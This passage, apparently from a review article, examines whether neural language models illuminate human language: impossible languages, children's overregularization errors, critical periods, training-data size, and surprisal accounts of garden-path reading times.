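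They also found that perplexity varied far more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian were harder than every altered version of the other languages. Like the pooled test by Yang and colleagues, this is evidence against a sharp boundary in perplexity, but the variation may reflect differences between the texts as much as differences in learning.

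### Other designs and larger models

Not all neural networks share GPT-2's bias. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 and a recurrent network on English, on reversed English, and on English with negation placed according to whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. GPT-2 learned ordinary English best in most comparisons and had the most trouble with reversed sentences, while the recurrent network's performance barely differed across the three. Mitchell and Bowers had also used recurrent networks, which may be why their results looked so favourable to Chomsky.

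Wang and Ma ran each experiment only once, and GPT-2's marked difficulty with full reversal conflicts with the other studies. On the BabyLM text, the odd-even rule made almost no difference to GPT-2. Futrell and Mahowald would predict that such rules are hard for Transformers, since adding one word changes the answer. But perplexity averaged over all words is a poor test of a rule that affects only a few of them.

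The results for larger models matter more. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with Kallini and colleagues' alterations. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
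|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Full reversal | 1.1% | −0.5% | not reported |
| Token counting | 8.1% | 0.2% | not reported |
| Word counting | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

In the largest model, the gap nearly disappeared for word counting, the alteration closest to what linguists mean by an impossible rule. This result is the best evidence so far for Chomsky's description of the models. The bias that Kallini and colleagues found may be partly a weakness of small models that more capable ones overcome.

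However, Llama and Qwen had already learned from huge amounts of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered sentences. Someone who speaks English can learn a code based on English much faster than someone who has to learn it as a first language. The experiment shows that large models can adapt to these rules, but not that they would acquire them as easily without that earlier training. A fair test would train large models from scratch on each language, as Kallini and colleagues did with the small one.

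Jia and colleagues attribute the shrinking gaps to a shift from grammar to meaning in larger models. Their argument is partly circular. They count a language as keeping its meaning if a model could learn to undo the alteration, and then explain the model's success by saying the language kept its meaning.

### What counts as a human-like learner

In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Bowers and Mitchell argue that language models' successes at learning impossible languages matter more than their failures. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, a learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so a language model was bound to find some invented languages hard. But if it learns even a few impossible languages easily, they argue, it is not an adequate model of human learning. They add that models need far more words than children do, and conclude that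 the models lack the innate biases that make children quick learners.

Their logic is sound against anyone who claims that today's models learn as people do, but it does not support the claim in the *New York Times* essay that the models are "by design, unlimited in what they can 'learn'". If the theorems apply, no learner is unlimited, and researchers have to find out which languages are hard for a given learner. Shuffled languages were generally hard for GPT-2 trained from scratch, so the claim of "equal facility" is false in general, even if it is nearly true of reversal.

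Bowers and Mitchell stated that only two of Kallini and colleagues' languages were harder than English, but as Futrell and Mahowald point out in their reply, all of them were. Bowers and Mitchell are right, though, that some of the differences were tiny and that Futrell and Mahowald had described the wider literature too favourably. Futrell and Mahowald had cited Ziv and colleagues' study of models as proxies in support of human-like biases, but that study concluded that current models give no reason to think a learner without strong linguistic biases could explain such patterns.

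Futrell and Mahowald also argue that a model can be informative without rejecting impossible languages, because people may not reject them either. They cite a 2003 experiment in which Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught volunteers real rules of Italian and invented, impossible rules that depended on the positions of words. The volunteers learned the impossible rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones.

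Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite purpose. Musso and colleagues had scanned the volunteers' brains and found that a network including Broca's area, a region long associated with language, responded differently to the impossible rules. On Bolhuis and colleagues' view, people who work out a counting rule solve it as a puzzle rather than learning it as language.

Both readings fit the results. The experiment shows that equal success does not prove that a learner lacks a language faculty, which weakens any argument that relies only on how well a model learns. The volunteers were adults who already spoke a language, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a child could acquire a counting rule as part of a first language, and researchers cannot ethically raise a child on an impossible language to find out.

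If the difference in people lies in how they learn, researchers should look for a similar difference inside the models. Kallini and colleagues began this work by swapping internal states between sentences with singular and plural subjects to see which states controlled the marker. The models that had learned to count used much the same mechanism as the control model. Information about whether the subject was singular or plural stayed with the subject in the early layers, then moved to the position just before the marker. They found no sign of the separate treatment that Bolhuis and colleagues see in the brain, though tracking one marker in a small model is hardly comparable to a brain scan.

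Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, want researchers to use both the matches and the mismatches between models and human language. They propose starting with clear examples of possible and impossible languages, training models on both, and working out which biases explain the results. Researchers would then change the models, for instance by limiting their memory for earlier words, so that they separate the two groups better, and test them again. Each change would need a linking hypothesis, such as the assumption that a model's memory limit corresponds to a human one.

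In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models preliminary training on artificial structures to encourage a preference for human-like grammar. Natural language was easier than a locally shuffled version for all the models, including those without the preliminary training, so this comparison could not show that the training was needed.

Kallini and Potts hope that models improved in this way could eventually help decide whether a doubtful language is possible. A model would first have to succeed on languages that played no part in its design. A researcher who keeps adjusting a model until it rejects shuffled English has shown only that such a model can be built. Hunter's pairs would be a harder test, as long as nobody had used them to choose the model.

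## Children's errors and the course of learning

The studies of impossible languages measured how easily a model learned, and mostly ignored the mistakes it made while learning. Developmental psychologists take children's mistakes seriously, because a child who says "I feeled sick" has probably picked up a pattern rather than copied an adult. A network could end up with all the right forms without ever producing "feeled", or after making errors that no child makes. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued about whether such a network could still explain how children learn, mostly using the English past tense as the test case.

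### Why "feeled" is common and "wang" is rare

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed". Others follow less common patterns, such as "sing, sang" and "ring, rang", and a few, like "go, went", follow none. A child can therefore make two kinds of error: adding "-ed" to an irregular verb ("feeled") or extending an irregular pattern to a regular verb ("wang" for "winged").

In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), Marcus, Pinker and colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms spoken by 83 children and found a median rate of 2.5% for errors like "feeled". For *Weird Past Tense Forms* (1995), Xu and Pinker searched about 20,000 forms from nine children and found that errors like "brang", together with blends and other odd forms, occurred about 0.2% of the time. Errors like "feeled" are therefore rare, though more common than errors like "brang".

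Psychologists describe this learning as U-shaped. A child first says "came", then sometimes "comed", and finally "came" again. Marcus and colleagues confirmed that children use the correct form for a long time before the first error. But the errors never outnumbered the correct forms, so the dip is shallow. A child can also switch between the correct and incorrect forms of a verb several times.

Pinker and Prince attributed the errors to two mechanisms. Memory stores the irregular forms, and a rule adds "-ed" to any verb for which memory supplies no form. A child who fails to retrieve "felt" falls back on the rule and says "feeled". Neither mechanism produces "wang". But a learner with only one mechanism might show the same asymmetry if it generalised from the number of different verbs that follow each pattern. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018)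 used 4,039 English verbs from a standard database. Only 168 of them are irregular, and those are divided among several patterns.

### The network of 1986

David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network with one mechanism and no explicit rule. It learned from 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular, to turn the sounds of a verb into those of its past tense. The unordered sound features that Pinker and Prince objected to came from overlapping triples of sounds, so that "cat" became start-c-a, c-a-t and a-t-end. This encoding lost information, since "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight), two words of the Australian language Oykangand, have exactly the same triples. It also gave "slit" and "silt" no triples in common.

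In their 1988 critique, Pinker and Prince estimated that the network preferred the correct past tense for only about 67% of verbs. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* reports that the network did worse on 86 verbs it had not seen in training, giving 37 wrong or ambiguous answers. Many of its errors were unlike children's. It produced "ated" for "ate" and often gave regular verbs irregular forms, such as "pang" for "pinged".

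The network did reproduce the U-shaped curve, but only because Rumelhart and McClelland trained it on irregular verbs first and then suddenly added many regular ones. They argued that young children's vocabularies change in the same way. Pinker and Prince cited evidence that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in speech to children stays constant, and that children's early vocabulary is not skewed towards irregulars. The training schedule that produced the curve was therefore unrealistic.

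### Later networks

Kirov and Cotterell trained a recurrent network that reads a verb's sounds in order and produces the past tense one sound at a time. They compared it with a program that Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes designed to learn explicit rules.

| Verbs | Network correct | Rule-learning program correct |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, in the training set | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Regular, new | 98.9% | 100% |
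| Irregular, in the training set | 97.6% | 0% |
| Irregular, new | 28.6% | 0% |

The network's low score on new irregular verbs is not a weakness, since someone who has never heard "threw" has no way to know it. Whenever it got one of these verbs wrong, it added "-ed", as in "throwed", and it produced no blends. But its few errors on regular verbs included "thun" for "thinned", a kind of error that children rarely make.

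The network alternated between correct and incorrect past tenses of individual verbs, even though the mix of verbs stayed the same throughout training. After 5 passes through the training set it produced "clinged", after 11 "clung", after 14 "clinged", and after 18 "clung". For "fly", it alternated between "flied" and "flew", with a stray "flay". This resembles the alternation seen in children, although Kirov and Cotterell do not claim that the network mirrors child development.

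They also compared the network with people on invented verbs, such as "rife", which might become "rifed" or "rofe". Its probabilities correlated with people's choices at 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, against 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule-learning program. But in *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater retrained the network several times and found that these correlations varied from run to run. Averaged over many runs, the network fitted people's choices less well than the older rule-learning program. The network could learn the past tense, which critics had said such systems could not do, but there was still little evidence that it extended the patterns to new verbs as people do.

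Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, looked for a U-shape in a much simpler task that did not involve language. A network learned to reproduce a wave, except that in one short stretch the correct values were 0.8 higher. Its predictions for that stretch reached about 0.65 above the wave, fell to 0.43 while it was learning the wave better, and then rose towards 0.8. The dip was deepest when exceptions made up 2.5% of the examples, and it almost vanished at 40%.

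This suggests that a U-shape does not require a change in the input, but the early success may be partly accidental. The exceptional values in this task lie close to zero, so a network that had learned nothing and output zero everywhere would score about 0.70. Sabatelli also tried three other curves, and one produced almost no dip. On that curve, outputting zero everywhere would score about −0.48. The dip may therefore depend on where the exceptions lie, in which case the network did not learn them early and then forget them.

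### Someone laughed the man

Children overgeneralise sentence patterns as well as word endings. "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball" are both English, but adults say "Someone made the man laugh", not "Someone laughed the man". In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) prompted text-davinci-002 to rate sentences like these last two, for many verbs, on a five-point scale. For each verb, they calculated the difference between the model's ratings of the two patterns. These differences correlated at 0.92 with those from adult raters, accounting for about 85% of the variation between verbs. The correlations were 0.84 and 0.90 for the two patterns separately.

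In the *PNAS* study, the same model had done little better than chance at judging whether single sentences were grammatical. Here it saw both versions of a sentence together, after some practice with the scale. Its success shows that a model can fail one test of judgement and still provide evidence about how speakers judge sentences.

Ambridge and Blything conclude that the model is the leading theory of how speakers learn and represent these restrictions. The correlations support only part of this conclusion, because the raters were adults. The model matched what people know after they have stopped making the errors, and the study did not examine whether the model had ever made them. An informal test suggested that a related model could extend the restriction to new verbs. Given three invented verbs for ways of laughing, falling and disappearing, it favoured the version with "made" by about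 75 to 25. Ambridge and Blything had to use this less capable model because OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-002, and the withdrawal also makes their main result hard to check.

Psychologists have two main explanations of how children stop making these errors. Under preemption, a child who keeps hearing "made him laugh" where "laughed him" would have meant the same thing concludes that "laughed him" is wrong. Under entrenchment, hearing "laugh" often in any other pattern is enough for the child to reach that conclusion. Counts in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) show why preemption could work. The pattern with "make" accounts for 99 of 1,781 uses of "laugh", but only 11 of 10,958 uses of "break", which can take an object directly. The models' tendency to overgeneralise fluctuated during training, and it is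 not yet known whether anything similar happens in children.

### Learning a second language late

People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who start early. Adults who stop hearing their first language tend to keep it, whereas children can lose theirs. One study found that Korean-born adoptees in France no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. Researchers call these critical-period effects.

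One explanation for critical-period effects is that the brain becomes less plastic as it matures, following an innate timetable. Another is that learning itself causes them. In some early simulations, a network's units moved towards extreme values as training went on, after which new errors changed them very little. A strong version of the second explanation predicts that every successful statistical learner will show critical-period effects.

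In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues tested this prediction. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa from scratch on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language and six passes through the text. They put German or Finnish first to measure how well the models learned English as a second language, and English first to measure forgetting.

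| Training | Human counterpart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages from the start | Child who grows up bilingual | Second language slightly worse than with a late start |
| One language, then only the other | Late learner who loses contact with the first language | Second language learned well, first almost entirely forgotten |
| One language, then both | Late learner who keeps using the first language | First language kept |
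| One language, then only the other, with plasticity reduced | Late learner whose brain has matured | First language partly kept, second much worse |

Without the added reduction in plasticity, the models differed from people in both respects. A late start did not harm their second language, and they did not retain their first language without practice. When Constantinescu and colleagues extended training to 48 passes per language, the disadvantage of learning both languages together largely disappeared, but even after this longer training the models lost much of their first language when they switched to the second.

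This mismatch is informative because the prediction covered every successful statistical learner, whether or not it resembled a child, so one successful learner without critical-period effects refutes it. If the effects had appeared, the experiment would have been evidence against the claim that they require innate constraints. Constantinescu and colleagues rightly treat their result as only weak evidence for that claim, because another learner, perhaps the human one, might still lose its plasticity through experience.

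A defender of the strong prediction could say that the models were not successful learners, because the GPT-2 models scored about 75% on English minimal pairs, while people agree with the expected answers 89% of the time. The training procedure raises a more serious doubt. The adjustments made to a model normally get smaller as training proceeds, but Constantinescu and colleagues followed common practice and reset them to a larger size when the second language began, which may have restored plasticity that the model would otherwise have lost. Repeating the experiment without the reset would show how much it matters.

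To imitate maturation, they changed what the model was trying to minimise while it learned the second language:

total cost = prediction error on the second language + λ · cost of changing what matters for the first

The last term grows as the parameters important for the first language move away from their earlier values. If λ is zero, the model is as plastic as before. If λ is very large, the model keeps its first language but learns almost nothing of the second. At intermediate values both human effects appeared together, so a single loss of plasticity could in principle cause both. But the researchers chose the value at which the model did about equally well in the two languages, and did not check whether this matched the proficiency of real late learners.

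### A hundred million words

These models were trained on more text than a child hears, though far less than a commercial model is. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, according to Kodner and colleagues. *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) puts the total at about 100 million by the age of ten, while *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) gives the same figure for a typical 13-year-old. GPT-3 was trained on about 200 billion words.

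In a 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ethan Wilcox and Elissa Newport put the training data of current models at 30 trillion words, 300,000 times a child's 100 million. Another commentary, by Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt, contrasts a model's "450 million years of input" with an 18-month-old's 450 days. Their figure for the model overstates the gap, because hearing 30 trillion words at ten million a year would take about three million years.

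In their commentary, Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson describe a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic that children seem to master from no more than 20 million words. Adults accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model they tested in 2024 was right 57% of the time, and nearly all the others were below chance, although the largest online collection of Icelandic text has about 2.6 billion words. Some of the models' errors may reflect the task, which was to judge sentences, but the contrast with speakers is very large.

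BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, invites researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Wilcox and Newport conclude that the resulting models still fall short of people, and that current designs cannot make the right generalisations from a plausible amount of text. In the first year, the organisers' strongest model scored roughly 75% on minimal pairs, about the same as Constantinescu and colleagues' GPT-2.

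This shortfall weakens Piantadosi's case, because he expected that methods for training on small datasets would inevitably improve. Kodner and colleagues reply that engineers have mostly pursued larger datasets, and that any learner that succeeds with little data will need strong built-in preferences. In an example from Thomas McCoy's commentary, he and his colleagues first trained a network on many artificial languages that fit a generative theory of syllables, which gave it preferences derived from that theory. It then learned new syllable patterns from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000.

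That result shows that suitable preferences can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, but not that children have those preferences. Warstadt and Bowman argue that researchers should try giving models images, video and other speakers to interact with before concluding that a learner needs more innate knowledge of language.

### The order in which children learn

Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman argue in their commentary that models would differ from children even if both had the same amount of input. Children's early vocabulary contains many names for concrete objects. Verbs and adjectives follow, and words like "of" and "the" come late, although they are the most frequent words children hear. Models' early output is mostly "the", full stops and commas. Children also use single words meaningfully before they combine them, while models produce complex grammatical strings long before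 the strings make sense.

McDermott-Hinman and Feiman suggest that children learn object names early because they can see what the names refer to. If so, the different order in which models learn words is evidence that text is a poor substitute for a child's experience, not that models lack a mechanism specific to language. They also cite the critical-period study in favour of a maturational, language-specific explanation. The study is better evidence that the explanation is maturational than that it is language-specific, because the added penalty made the whole network less plastic and would do the same to a network learning something other than language.

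Their strongest example is children who go beyond their input. Deaf children without access to a sign language invent gesture systems with more structure than their families' gestures. At a school for the deaf in Nicaragua, successive groups of pupils developed a shared sign system into a language with new grammatical devices. A model trained to predict existing text has no comparable need to communicate, so its failure to invent grammar is hard to interpret. Simple networks trained on tasks that require cooperation do develop rudimentary codes, but nothing so far resembles the Nicaraguan case.

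Futrell and Mahowald accept in their reply that models may not learn in the same order as children. They argue that models can still help explain how language can be learned, and they recommend research on the course of learning and on communication. This is a good defence of models as proofs of learnability, but not as theories of how children learn, because such theories must also predict the order in which children learn and the errors they make.

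Lidz and Howitt object that language models inherently do not allow developmental analysis. They prefer explicit models of acquisition that explain why children understand the basic structure of simple clauses at 15 to 16 months, a few months before they understand questions with a displaced object. On their account, children need to know how simple clauses are structured to recognise such questions. But researchers can test a language model at any point in training, as Kirov and Cotterell did with "cling". They could train one on about as much speech as a child hears and check whether it learns simple clauses before questions. They could then remove some of the evidence about simple clauses from the training data and see whether the model takes longer to learn questions.

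## Reading times and sentences that mislead the reader

Researchers also compare language models with adult readers. People spend longer on some words than on others, partly because some words are harder to predict. Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy extended in 2008, offers the linking hypothesis that a word's reading time rises in proportion to its surprisal, a measure in bits of how unpredictable the word is in context. Each additional bit therefore adds the same number of milliseconds. In the strongest version of the theory, grammar and meaning make a word harder to read only by making it less predictable.

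Psychologists used to estimate predictability by asking people to guess the next word. This method cannot distinguish a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one with a probability of 1 in 100,000, because hardly anyone would guess either. The two words differ by 6.6 bits of surprisal (negative log probability), which matters a great deal if reading difficulty depends on surprisal. Language models give such words different probabilities, and the resulting surprisal predicts how long people spend on the words of stories, novels and news articles. But these texts contain few difficult sentences, so they are an easy test of a theory that is supposed to explain all reading difficulty.

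### From bits to milliseconds

A harder test uses garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards the wrong interpretation. In Thomas Bever's example from 1970, "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and then have no place for "fell". The sentence means the same as "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", which isn't misleading. The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend on "fell", and often on any words just after it, in the misleading version.

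Suppose that after "barn" a reader gives the correct interpretation a probability of only 1/16. Suppose also that "fell" has a probability of 1/64 on that interpretation and cannot occur on the other. Then:

misleading version: 1/16 × 1/64 = 1/1024, or 10 bits

clear version: 1 × 1/64 = 1/64, or 6 bits

If reading slows by 2 milliseconds (ms) per bit, the predicted delay is

(10 − 6) bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms

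The probabilities are invented for illustration. The 4 extra bits come entirely from how unlikely the correct interpretation seemed before "fell". Surprisal theory can therefore explain why the sentence is hard without assuming that readers go back and revise their interpretation.

### Three hundred milliseconds

In 2021, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen tested whether the theory also predicts the size of the delay. The theory allows only one slope, the number of milliseconds per bit, for ordinary and garden-path sentences alike, so they estimated it from ordinary sentences and applied it to three kinds of garden-path sentence. Their surprisal values came from recurrent networks and their reading times from two groups, of 73 and 224 people. The networks correctly predicted that people would slow down, but the predicted delays were far too short.

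Those groups were too small to show reliably which kind of sentence was hardest, so Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) collected data from 2,000 people for *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. Each person read 40 ordinary sentences and 52 test sentences, pressing a key to reveal each word and turn the previous one back into dashes. The test sentences included the three kinds in this table, with 24 matched sets. People found the first kind hardest and the last easiest.

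| Misleading version | Clear version | Tempting interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl gave the lamb food |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl attacked the lamb |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl found that the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl located the lamb |

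In sentences like the one with "fed", people took over 300 ms longer to read the three words starting at "remained" than in the clear version. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) give a simplified calculation in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* At roughly 2 ms per bit, the extra 4 bits predict a delay of 8 ms, nearly 40 times too short. A 300 ms delay would require a difference of 150 bits, which would make the words about 10⁴⁵ times less likely in the misleading version.

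A steeper slope would lengthen all the predicted delays by the same factor, leaving their order unchanged, so it could not correct the models' failure to predict which kinds of sentence are hardest. Huang and colleagues also found that surprisal only partly explained why some sentences of a given kind were harder than others.

### Larger models, poorer fit

In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that, for ordinary text, models newer and larger than GPT-2 predict the next word more accurately, but their surprisal predicts reading times less well. The best fit to reading times comes from models about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

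One explanation is that large models are too good at predicting rare words. A model trained on millions of articles may assign a high probability to an obscure surname that makes a human reader pause. Oh and Linzen attribute the poor fit partly to this superhuman long-term memory for facts and texts, and partly to the short-term memory that helps models with nested clauses. Memorisation of the passages used in the reading experiments cannot be the whole explanation, because the trend also appeared in models trained on text that hardly overlapped with those passages.

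Garden-path sentences show a similar trend. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 409 sets of surprisal estimates from several kinds of model. Models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, so they matched people less closely. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but nothing in the trend suggests that larger models would close the gap.

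### Three assumptions behind one prediction

The prediction of 8 ms depends on three assumptions:

- The model's probabilities are close to readers' own expectations.
- Reading time rises in proportion to surprisal.
- Unpredictability is the only source of the extra difficulty.

A wrong prediction shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Rejecting the first would count against the model as a stand-in for readers, and rejecting the second against the linking hypothesis as Hale and Levy stated it. Only rejecting the third would refute the claim that prediction alone explains the difficulty. More recent studies have tried to test the three separately.

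The models' probabilities might differ from people's because the models give too little weight to grammar. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) tested this by measuring the predictability of grammatical structure separately from that of words, but the predicted delays were still too short.

Models might also keep track of more interpretations at once than people do. In the horse example, a reader who had dropped the correct interpretation should find "fell" far more surprising than 10 bits. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with models that build explicit sentence structures as they predict words. They limited the number of structures a model could keep at each word, from 1,000 down to one. Lower limits generally increased the garden-path effect, but the effect was smallest with only one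 structure, because the model then analysed even the clear sentences badly. No limit brought the predicted delays anywhere near the human ones, and neither did removing every correct structure by hand.

They conclude that readers must do more than predict, such as reanalyse the sentence. But the result also reveals a weakness in the models. "Remained" is ungrammatical on the wrong interpretation, so a reader committed to that interpretation should find the word nearly impossible, yet the models gave it a fairly high probability. A model with a stricter grammar might predict a longer delay.

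### Moving on and looking back

The eye-tracking study provides better evidence that prediction is only part of the explanation. Timkey, Huang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading whole sentences. These readers could look back, which they cannot do when a key reveals one word at a time. The researchers separated the times when readers moved on from the times when they looked back. The table gives the average effect across the three kinds of garden-path sentence and the largest effect predicted by any of the main models.

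| Effect of the misleading version | At the revealing word: people | Model | At the next word: people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time when readers moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in looking back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time, including rereading, when readers looked back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers moved on without looking back, surprisal predicted nearly the whole delay. The main exception was in sentences like the one with "fed", at the word after the one that reveals the misreading, where people slowed by 33 ms but GPT-2 predicted 11 ms. When readers looked back, the predictions were ten to twenty times too small. Timkey, Huang and colleagues take the first result as evidence that the models' expectations are close to people's. They therefore attribute the second result to some other process, probably detecting and repairing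 a wrong analysis of the sentence.

The agreement for forward reading is less decisive than it looks, because sorting the occasions in this way removes many of the hardest ones from that group. Readers who moved on may have been misled less often. Still, the models would have to assign extraordinary surprisal to explain the rereading. The highest surprisal of any word in the test sentences was 25 bits, from the model with the steepest slope. Even if such a word were perfectly predictable in the clear version, the most generous slope would give

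25 bits × 12.4 ms per bit = 310 ms

which is well below the delay at the next word.

The study also tested the assumption that reading time rises in proportion to surprisal. If each additional bit adds more reading time than the last, the predicted delays could be longer. The researchers therefore compared words with the same surprisal in ordinary and garden-path sentences. In one comparison, of words with surprisals between 12 and 15 bits, people who looked back took an average of 802 ms before moving on in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences. If surprisal alone determined the time, the two averages should have been about the same, whatever the shape of the curve.

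### A model trained on the delays

That comparison relied on the surprisal values of existing models, and a different model might assign different ones. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 further on Huang and colleagues' data so that its surprisal predicted people's reading times more accurately. They then tested it on garden-path sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words at the critical point. The table shows how much of the human delay the smallest GPT-2 predicted at the word after "remained" or its equivalent.

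| Kind of sentence | Original GPT-2 | After training on reading times |
|---|---|---|
| "The girl fed the lamb remained …" | 7% | 73% |
| "When the girl attacked the lamb remained …" | 15% | 73% |
| "The girl found the lamb remained …" | 19% | 83% |

The retrained model also put the three kinds in the right order of difficulty, and it predicted reading times for ordinary text better than before. What it learned carried over from one construction to another. When it was trained only on sentences like the one with "fed", the delay it predicted for those like the one with "found" rose from 9.6 ms to 51.5 ms.

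A method that could fit any reading times would prove little, so Yoshida and colleagues also tested it on a difficulty that most researchers attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The best retrained model captured only 22% of this difference, and its fit to ordinary reading times usually got worse.

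These results undermine the inference that no model's surprisal could explain garden-path effects because every model so far has failed to, but they do not show that prediction causes the effects. The retrained GPT-2 became worse at predicting text, with its perplexity on one collection of stories rising from 53 to 80. Its probabilities now partly reflected how long people take to read, whereas surprisal theory is about how strongly readers expect each word. If researchers may choose whatever probabilities fit the reading times, almost no reading time could count against the theory.

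Yoshida and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They suggest restricting how models learn their probabilities, for instance by training them on only as much text as a person encounters, or requiring evidence that readers keep the competing interpretations in mind. Their data also came from readers who could not look back. A stronger test would be whether the retrained model can predict both the short delays when readers move on and the long ones when they reread.

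### What the failure revealed about readers

Psychologists had proposed by the early 1980s that readers reanalyse garden-path sentences. Language models added an estimate of how much of the difficulty comes from prediction. Without that estimate, a delay of 300 ms might mean only that the word was extremely surprising. The estimates fell short of the actual delays across many kinds and sizes of model, and the shortfall was concentrated where readers looked back. This is good evidence that people do something there besides predict. GPT-2 could help to show this even though it failed as a complete theory of reading.

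Researchers have used the shortfall to look for a better measure. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, separate the surprise about a sentence's structure from the surprise about the word itself:

surprisal = change in beliefs about structure + remaining surprisal of the word

In the example of the horse, 4 of the 10 bits for "fell" come from switching to the correct structure, and 6 come from the word itself once the structure is known. The last word of "The dog chased the table" is much more surprising than the last word of "The dog chased the cat", but the two sentences have the same structure. Surprisal theory predicts that every bit adds the same amount of reading time, but revising the structure may slow readers more than an equally surprising noun does.

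Zhou and colleagues built a program that assigns probabilities to whole sentence structures and measured how much those probabilities changed at each word. Of the measures they compared, only this one put the three kinds of garden-path sentence in the right order of difficulty. It matched people best when it gave more weight to the most probable structures, which suggests that readers keep track of only a few. However, the delays it predicted were too short, and it was no better than the other measures at predicting which sentences within a kind were hardest. Structural revision is therefore a promising explanation of why some constructions are harder than others, but it does not yet explain the full length of the delays.

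### Marr's levels and the visiting aliens

Even an accurate prediction of reading times would not show how readers produce them. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system: what it computes and why (the computational level), what representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level), and what physical parts carry out those steps (the implementation level). For example, two people can add 27 and 15 using different steps, one by carrying digits on paper and the other by counting beads. Researchers usually present surprisal theory as a computational-level theory.

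In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips (2026) argue that psychologists have made a similar mistake before. In the 1960s, some tried to predict how hard a sentence was to understand from the number of grammatical transformations needed to derive it. That theory is now a cautionary tale, though some of its findings survived. Nair and Phillips think that surprisal theory again relies on a single measure of difficulty. They accept that language models describe the effects of predictability well, but don't think it follows that readers calculate probabilities. They want theories of the individual steps in comprehension, and think models are useful partly because they show the limits of predictability as an explanation.

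The garden-path research supports them on this point. Total reading time includes both the time readers spend moving forward and the time they spend looking back. Surprisal explained one much better than the other, which researchers could see only when they measured the two separately.

In the commentary *Are language models models?*, Philip Resnik (2026) objects to calling language models "model systems", arguing that the parts of a model must correspond to parts of the thing it represents. Language models do not resemble brains at the implementation level. At the algorithmic level, Futrell and Mahowald expect systems that solve the same hard problem to arrive at similar methods. Resnik replies that sharks and dolphins both find prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins listen for echoes. Medical researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferret lungs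 work like human lungs, but nobody has comparable evidence about language models.

Resnik then imagines two aliens, Abbot and Costello, who are the product of billions of years of their own evolution. Within a year of landing, they have read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists, and they invite scientists to examine their brains. Resnik asks why anyone would expect to find the same mechanisms there as in ours, and calls the inference from human-like fluency to human-like mechanisms the "argument from amazingness". Resnik also doubts that one elegant computational principle will explain language, because evolution modifies old parts instead of producing new systems from scratch.

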